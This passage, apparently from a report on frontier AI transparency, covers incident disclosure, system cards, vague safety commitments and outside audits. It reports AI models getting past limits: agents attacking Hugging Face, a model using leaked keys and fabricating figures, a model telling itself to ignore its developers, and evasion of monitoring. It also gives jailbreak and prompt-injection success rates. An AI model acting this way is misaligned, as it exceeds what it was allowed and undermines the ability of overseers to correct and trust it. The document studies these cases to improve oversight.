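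It is also unclear how much harm makes an incident "serious". After discovering another security incident, known as RubyGems, OpenAI did not send the AI Office a formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Regulators can ask questions without a formal report, but only about events they have heard of. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

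### OpenAI's own deadlines

The public may not learn of an incident that a company reports to a regulator. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to disclose after AI systems break out of their controls. After the Hugging Face attack, reporters uncovered more misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents on the public internet, including an episode involving a wiki. According to a Reuters report cited by The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about that episode for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

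OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The company said it was "past time" to define one, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed the EU code of practice, a standard with deadlines.

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure for disclosing safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, will take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay the details for security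 or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders.

The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed that day show how much existing laws may miss. In one, a model could not find some earnings data, so it searched public code for leaked access keys and then made the figures up. In another, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Some of this looks like the deception that SB 53 covers, but the law would apply only if the deception also materially increased catastrophic risk. The earliest incident occurred the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

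The new deadlines should shorten such delays in simple cases, though by less if they are counted only from when OpenAI has categorized the case. The procedure sets no fixed deadline for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which involved another company and a long investigation. In July, OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it, faster than the new procedure requires even in simple cases. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent for long.

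## What to publish about a deployment

People deciding whether to use Marlow, or whether to object to its release, rely mainly on the system card that the company publishes with the model. Incident reports come too late for these decisions because they explain what has already gone wrong.

### What a useful system card contains

A hospital that wants Marlow to handle patient records will look for different things in the card than a researcher who suspects the company has underestimated a danger. Both need enough detail to reach their own conclusion. The card should therefore cover

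- what Marlow can do, and how close its dangerous abilities come to the company's thresholds;
- how testers measured this, including the version, the tools and the computing power they used;
- the failures the company knows about and has not fixed;
- the safeguards, the products that have them and how testers tried to defeat them;
- what outside testers found, and how much time and access they had;
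- why the company decided to release the model, including the best argument against doing so;
- every later change to the card, with its date.

A test score means little without a comparison. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of 322 questions about fixing virology experiments, in which a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. Astra scored about 56%, or 63% if refusals count as successes. A group of 36 virologists averaged 22%, and OpenAI had set its warning level at 31%. Readers can use these figures to see that Astra is well past the warning level and to debate whether that level is set correctly.

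More detail does not always make a card more useful. In June 2026, Anthropic published a single card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blogger who regularly reviews such cards puts its length at 319 pages and admits to skipping parts. A summary at the front helps if it includes the bad news. OpenAI summarised Astra's safety in seven points, including that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

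### What readers can learn about GPT-6 Astra

Astra's card covers the model's abilities and the test methods well. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a web browser, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and told the company's experts not to offer any ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. A reader told only that Astra "can hack a browser" would not know how long it took or how little human help it had.

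The card is also fairly frank about failures. In one set of workplace tests, Astra tried to get round a warning or a blocked action in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admits that its new monitor for misaligned behaviour cannot automatically pause some requests that customers send through its developer interface. A business that knows this can choose a different setup.

Outside findings are less favorable. OpenAI's own results imply that an attacker who hides malicious instructions in material that Astra reads would succeed about 3% of the time with 15 independent tries. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used a different set of attacks and found a rate of 8.5% for 15 tries. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The card notes that the institute had limited time and could not finish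 testing Astra as an agent, so readers know not to treat its work as a full check.

OpenAI says much less about the training data, which it covers in one sentence. It calls the datasets "diverse" and mentions filtering, partly to reduce personal information. The lack of detail matters for safety because OpenAI suspects that Astra had already seen some answers to one hacking test. Without knowing more about the data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Astra had seen answers to other tests too.

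OpenAI only partly explains its decision to release the model. It lists the disasters it considered, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in to financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It also says that an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and that the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. But both relied on an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI only summarizes in the card. OpenAI says the full report includes details that could help attackers. That is plausible, but readers cannot tell whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the case for release.

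OpenAI has kept a dated log of changes to the card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a mistake in the setup. It also added results from updated alignment tests and kept the original ones for comparison. On 9 September it removed a chart that it thought might confuse people, and readers now need an old copy of the card to see it. Anthropic handled one correction better in its June card. Two days after publication, it noted in the log that Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation at "high effort", not "max effort" as it had first written, so readers could see both the mistake and the correction.

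### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even a good card is of little use if it arrives after people have made their decisions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but did not publish a card with it. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental", a limited way to get feedback before improving the model. Doshi said that Google had carried out safety tests and red-teaming, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch and after it had opened the model to users of the free version of its app.

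Google's explanation has some merit, since an experimental model may change quickly and a card written on the first day could soon be out of date. But a dated log of changes solves that problem. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, it could have published the results and labeled them preliminary.

The "experimental" label also did not reduce the risk to users. For three weeks they had to take Google's word that the tests had gone well, and outside experts had no results to criticise while the rollout could still be changed. The Deep Think update of February 2026 left outsiders in a similar position for a week. A company that can postpone its card by calling a release experimental can also decide how long the experiment lasts. It would be better to require the card before the public can use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

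### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only four of thirteen companies had tested their main model for risks before release and published the results at release. The four were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, which was assessed on Gemini 2.5, was not among them.

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. For example, a company gets a point if it discloses how it protects the model's weights from theft.

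The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers used public information to compile reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding to the index.

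The companies' average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. They did much better on release practices and usage rules, at 69% each.

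Safety results are more relevant to judging a deployment than the overall score. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the safeguard tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good test results help sell a model, while publishing risks could increase a company's legal liability.

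The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but much of the drop may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), published in November, uses the drop as evidence that companies have not improved, but the comparison cannot support that conclusion. The paper still relies on the 2025 edition of the index, which appears to be the latest.

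The evidence that companies have become less cooperative is better. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

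The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by writing candidly about a dangerous model. It also gives water use the same weight as risk tests. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list, but IBM estimated that one of its models cost only about $10 million to build. A company with a frontier model has more secrets that competitors and attackers would want.

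### Why internal deployment needs its own report

A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, but it may have been using the model internally for months. Some models never get a card because the company never releases them. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot try such a model, so they know even less about it than about a public model with a poor card.

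Internal models can also do harm that is hard to spot from outside the company. A misaligned model that helps with AI research could insert weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's reporting duty for internal use does not specify what companies should disclose about these deployments.

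They focus on models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure. Their definition includes models that are also available to the public. This is sensible, because a public model may have more access and fewer restrictions when the company's own staff use it. They sort the information into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to report | Main risks of reporting it |
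|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how they score on tests of AI research | Competitors may learn about research plans and speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction | Competitors may copy working methods, and light supervision may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitors and limits are in place, and how staff have tried to defeat them | Attackers or misaligned models may learn how to evade them |
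| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, and how staff report problems | Weak procedures may embarrass the company, and competitors may use them to excuse their own |

Charnock and colleagues accept that answering every question would be a burden, so they prioritise four disclosures. Companies should describe the worrying behaviour they watch for and how they plan to respond. They should explain broadly how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public models, and list the safeguards on internal use. They should also report what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

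That last figure would be especially useful. Experts have a chance to catch sabotage if they review nearly every change a model makes to its successor's training, but the company depends much more on its automatic monitors if they review only one change in twenty. Astra's card has a section on internal deployment but gives no figure for human review.

Charnock and colleagues prefer regular, separate reports to an extra section in each system card, because internal use continues between releases. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. If little has changed, the report could mostly confirm the previous one. To limit the extra work, companies that already write confidential quarterly summaries for California could publish a redacted version.

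### What to withhold

The best reason to withhold information is that publishing it would help someone cause harm. Marlow's developer should not publish a working jailbreak, the exact rules of its filters or an unfixed software flaw. But it can usually publish how often its safeguards fail without explaining how to make them fail. Security is a weaker excuse than companies sometimes suggest. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the thirteen companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

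Trade secrets deserve some protection too. A company will have less reason to spend heavily on a better training method if it must hand the method to competitors. Publishing some facts could also make the race between companies worse. If Marlow's developer revealed that it had moved half its computing power to automated AI research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Many secrets lose their value quickly, though, so delaying publication by a few months may be enough. The company can also publish a rough range instead of an exact figure.

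Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, but companies may look less hard for weaknesses if they must publish every one they find. Confidential reviews can reduce this problem, and Charnock and colleagues argue that they make companies more open with reviewers. However, users would still not know about the weaknesses. A reasonable compromise is to let a company fix a flaw in its internal procedures before publishing the details, but to require prompt disclosure of any failure that users need to know about to protect themselves.

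When a company publishes a report rather than only sending it privately to a regulator, any expert can look for mistakes, customers can compare companies, and everyone can later check what the company said against what happened. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend writing a general version of the report for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted outside evaluators. The fuller version can include details of the monitors and of how independently the models work. This works only if the recipients have the time and expertise to read it properly, and if the public version is accurate about the overall level of risk.

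The public version should also mark what the company has removed. If Marlow's card leaves out a biology test without a note, readers cannot tell whether the company skipped the test, got a bad result or had a good reason for secrecy. A useful note would explain what kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen the full text.

OpenAI did some of this in Astra's card. It withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, along with the details of the attacks, because some users might not yet have installed fixes. It also kept its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of the card but shared them with a few trusted outsiders. The biological scenarios may need to stay secret indefinitely, but OpenAI could commit to publishing the software details once enough users have installed the fixes, when doing so should be safe.

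## Writing promises that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promises unless they know what those promises required, however much the company publishes about Marlow. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments.

### Eight commitments, thirty questions

The White House text mixes promised actions with explanations of why they matter, and it never specifies how much action would be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based directly on the text's wording. For example, they divided the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it.

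The researchers made 480 judgments, scoring sixteen companies on thirty indicators each. They looked for evidence in material each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, system cards and policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, giving a point only if public documents showed that the company had done what it promised. The whole team then settled any disagreements.

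OpenAI came first:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

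OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 points, or 83.3%. One of the five missing points was for a programme to detect insider threats, and another was for reporting the model's limitations. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting counts more than three times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws. If each commitment counted equally, OpenAI would score 85%, and the average for all sixteen companies would fall from 53% to 49%.

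Apple came last with four points, or 13%, although it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but they count Palantir as zero even though they give it all three points in their detailed results. Including those points leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 22.9%, which is still the lowest for any of the eight commitments.

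### When a zero means silence

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent programme for catching insider threats and keep it private because the details might help a thief. It might also have given a government information that it was not free to publish. Still, each of the three points for protecting weights was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

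A point can also be misleading. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies had nothing to mark because they made no audio or visual models. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation.

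The vague wording also made the commitments hard to score. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or about 76%. Had they scored by tossing coins, they would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments. A promise to protect children, for instance, could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

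A commitment should state precisely what its goal is and what evidence would show that the company has met it. It should also suit the company's role, because a promise to guard model weights means little from a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Finally, it should let the public check what happened, for example by requiring the company to report six months later on what it did about each commitment. The report could also separate new actions from those the company would have taken anyway.

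Safety frameworks are much more detailed than the White House text, but companies and their critics still disagree about what some of the frameworks' sentences require.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out.

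OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets several requirements for models with a High cyber rating, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses them internally on a large scale.

OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It monitored internal use only after the fact and admitted that this would not prevent harm well enough. Instead, it argued that the requirement did not apply, because the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

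The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

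The dispute is mostly about one row of a table in the framework. One column describes the risks of High cyber capability, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model could get around its controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

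OpenAI's reading is possible because its framework ties safeguards to the risks they are supposed to reduce, and the only risk in that row that clearly involves a misaligned model also involves long-range autonomy. Another part of the framework is unclear. One possible response listed under long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. Taken literally, this covers every High model, but it could mean only those with long-range autonomy.

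The critics' reading has better support. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misuse only for external deployment, and it could have added a condition about autonomy in the same place. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments OpenAI might use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is good enough. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a safeguards report, with evidence for its Safety Advisory Group to assess, instead of using it as a reason not to write one.

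At least one outsider had read the framework this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on the model's long-range autonomy, for which the company had no robust test. It relied on substitutes and expert judgment. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. But the model solved none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench.

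OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse when it could not rule out High cyber capability, but it did not apply the safeguards against misalignment when it could not reliably measure autonomy.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by changing its framework before the release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) again promised an update. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the framework from April 2025. By then, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts had questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the disputed safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

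### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule looks easier to check because it contains a number. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a condition for "system deployment", which was that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK. This test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The score is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

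Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a score of 71.9% for the new coding model. According to Gallagher, xAI thought the limit did not apply to a coding model, but xAI never mentions the limit in the card. The company wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

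This explanation is hard to reconcile with another passage in the card, where xAI says it ran these tests on a coding model because people could also use it for general chat. The framework's limit also has no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the limit applies "full stop", regardless of what a model can do or its purpose.

But elsewhere in the framework, xAI described its thresholds as ones it "may utilize" and wrote that the benefits of a particular type of release could outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. A coding model might qualify for this exception. On a plain reading, xAI broke its limit, and it did not invoke the exception in the card or explain which benefits justified the release. If a company can use an exception without announcing it, outsiders will struggle to hold it even to an exact number.

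The number may also measure the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a version of the LessWrong post published in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that lies in a test might never try to escape human control, and one that passes might still be dangerous. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a later xAI model a score of 47%, and another scored 49%. xAI may have made its models more honest, or it may have trained them just enough to pass.

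xAI's framework also had a limit on misuse. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders could not check this, because xAI used an internal set of questions and, as the LessWrong post points out, did not report in the card whether the model had met the limit. A date can be easier to check than a score. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), published in February 2025, the company planned to release an updated policy "within three months". Anyone with a calendar could see that the August framework was more than three months late.

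### Rewriting a vague promise

Some statements in company documents are too weak to break. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". These statements could lead to a useful rule, but so far they commit OpenAI to very little.

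OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a more definite promise about testing safeguards. The company will work with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants this and high-quality testing is available. But OpenAI could keep this promise without ever using outside testers, as long as it decided each time that the deployment didn't warrant them. If it did use them, an afternoon's work by one tester would satisfy the promise.

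Suppose Marlow's developer wants to make the same promise in a form that outsiders can check. It could write:

| Part of the promise | Wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | The head of safety arranges the tests. The chief executive may not approve a release without them. |
| Trigger | This rule applies before we give anyone except testers outside access to a model that we rate High or cannot rule out as High. It covers previews, updates and new modes. |
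| Action | Two outside organisations, in which we own no stake, try to defeat the safeguards. They test the release version with its filters on and off. |
| Deadline | Each organisation gets at least 20 working days, ending at least five working days before release. |
| Evidence | On release day we publish the testers' names, the dates of their access, the version they tested and a summary that they write themselves. We mark anything we remove for security reasons. |
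| Exceptions | We may release an urgent security fix before the tests. We announce this within two working days and finish the tests within 30. |
| Notice of change | We publish any change to this rule, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect. The old rule still covers any model whose tests have begun. |

Including specific numbers matters more than which numbers the company chooses. On release day, a reader can count the testers and check whether each had 20 working days and tested the right version. The reader still has to trust the company's description of the testers' access, unless the testers confirm it or evidence comes from inside the company.

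The trigger follows what OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex when it could not rule out High cyber capability. Without this wording, a company could avoid the tests by leaving a model's rating undecided. The trigger also covers previews and new modes, so a company can't avoid the tests by labeling a release differently.

After a better-drafted part, OpenAI's framework includes an exception that lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The judgment about overall risk leaves plenty of room for argument, but OpenAI could not properly use the exception in secret, because it must acknowledge the change publicly.

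OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule on alerts also specifies the teams involved, the trigger, the deadline and the action. But staff are only "expected to" pause the activity, which is weaker than "must". When OpenAI announced the rule, it also did not promise to publish how often staff met the deadline.

### How the company could still evade it

Marlow's developer could keep the new promise as written and still defeat its purpose. It could run easy tests and rate Marlow below High, so that the rule never applied. It could hire two inexperienced firms that depend on it for most of their income, or give good testers the full 20 days but let them send only a few requests an hour. It could also use Marlow internally for months without outside tests, because the rule covers only outside access.

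The company could even publish a terrible report and release Marlow the same day, since it promised only to have the tests done and publish the results. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex shows this is a realistic concern. Before the release, red-teamers found six jailbreaks that consistently defeated the monitor OpenAI used to block dangerous cyber requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each.

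OpenAI decided not to block the release over its red-teamers' findings, because it had other safeguards and planned to fix the weaknesses. That may have been reasonable, since account monitoring could still catch someone who got past the filter. But a promise only to run the tests would not have affected the decision.

The company could close this gap by deciding in advance which result would stop a release. For example, it could promise that if testers find a single jailbreak that works on most of an agreed set of dangerous requests, it will not release Marlow until the same testers confirm that the jailbreak no longer works. The testers should choose the requests, because the company would be tempted to pick easier ones. They should also state in their summary whether they had enough access. Although these additions make the promise longer, they make it easier for outsiders to see if the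 company evades it.

The hardest evasion to prevent is a change to the rule itself. The company could announce a weaker version today and start testing its next model under it in 61 days, once the notice period ends. The notice period gives critics time to object, and the old rule still covers current models, but a voluntary promise can't do much more than that.

### What precision costs

The new rule would delay a modest update to a High model for as long as a major release, even if the testers finished in a week. For a very capable model, 20 days might be too short to test it properly. There may be few organisations that can do this work well, and if they are all busy, the company has to wait or hire a less capable one. Anthropic's fixed three-month interval between tests caused similar problems.

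The notice period could also keep a bad rule in force for two months. The company could reduce this problem by letting changes take effect immediately if they only make the rule stricter, though people may disagree about which changes qualify. For instance, a change that adds testing days may not make the rule stricter overall if it also narrows what the testers may try.

Precision can make companies more cautious about promising anything. A company that promises 20 days for testing and gives 19 has clearly broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can argue that it did enough. Lawyers will tend to prefer vaguer promises, especially in documents with legal force. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI promises measures "as appropriate" to reduce risks to "acceptable levels". The framework includes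 no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, and a similar gap later led to a separate allegation against the company.

Companies can be more precise about some parts of a promise than others. Marlow's developer gives up little useful flexibility by fixing who arranges the tests, when they happen, what it publishes and how it announces exceptions. The testers should remain free to choose their own attacks, since a company can prepare for a fixed list. The company will have to revise its capability thresholds as models and tests change, but it can do so openly and before it knows how the next model scores.

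## Verifying what companies say

Marlow's developer could adopt the rule on outside testing and publish everything the rule requires, even if its managers had decided to release Marlow before anyone read the testers' findings. The published documents would look the same either way.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a mild example. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one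 of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, since it was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to two.

### What each kind of access can show

Outsiders with access to Marlow can measure the model's abilities and attack its safeguards, but they can't learn from it how staff use it or what managers knew when they approved it.

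Internal logs can settle some of those questions. For instance, an outsider could check whether OpenAI's staff follow its 30-minute rule by comparing the times of each top-severity alert and each pause. But logs contain only what the company chose to record, and there may be too many to read. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

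Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, or what one team knew and another didn't. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, an outsider interviewing both groups might have connected the activity one OpenAI team noticed in May with the crash other staff handled in July. Staff can misremember or avoid criticising their managers, so interviews are most useful for learning which records to ask for.

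Decision records, such as minutes, drafts and approvals, would help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI argued that its framework did not require safeguards against misalignment. Dated drafts could show whether OpenAI had always read the framework that way or adopted that reading when the safeguards weren't ready.

In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An outsider can check these sources against one another, but if all of the evidence comes through the company, a determined company could still mislead the reviewer by leaving something out.

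### Testing a model and auditing a company

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that none of the public models METR had tested could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks, so it also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

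A finding about a model can be useful, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic monitors its own use of the model or keeps its promises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Under the proposal in a paper on auditing led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), auditors would verify what a company says about safety and security. They would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Including best practice stops a company from passing just by following a weak policy.

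Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper treats this as the best current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more private information and look at the whole organisation. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another research non-profit, contributed to the paper, so some of the likely auditors helped make the case for auditing.

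Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around a company's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. "Our monitors cover every agent that can change training code" is much easier to test than "Our monitoring is robust", because a single uncovered agent would disprove it.

In March 2026, one employee of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company, meaning one in which evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents.

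Other researchers can often repeat a test on a public model, but they can't repeat an auditor's interviews or inspect the confidential logs an audit relies on. Audit findings also go out of date when the company changes its monitors or its staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions change.

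### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By the autumn of 2026 both companies had agreed to give evaluators access for longer. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees were getting employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

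OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, set out narrower agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
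- Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

The two companies' terms differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
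| Choice of questions | A broad remit, including whether the company follows its safety practices | Topics agreed in advance, with some freedom inside each topic |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Payment | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
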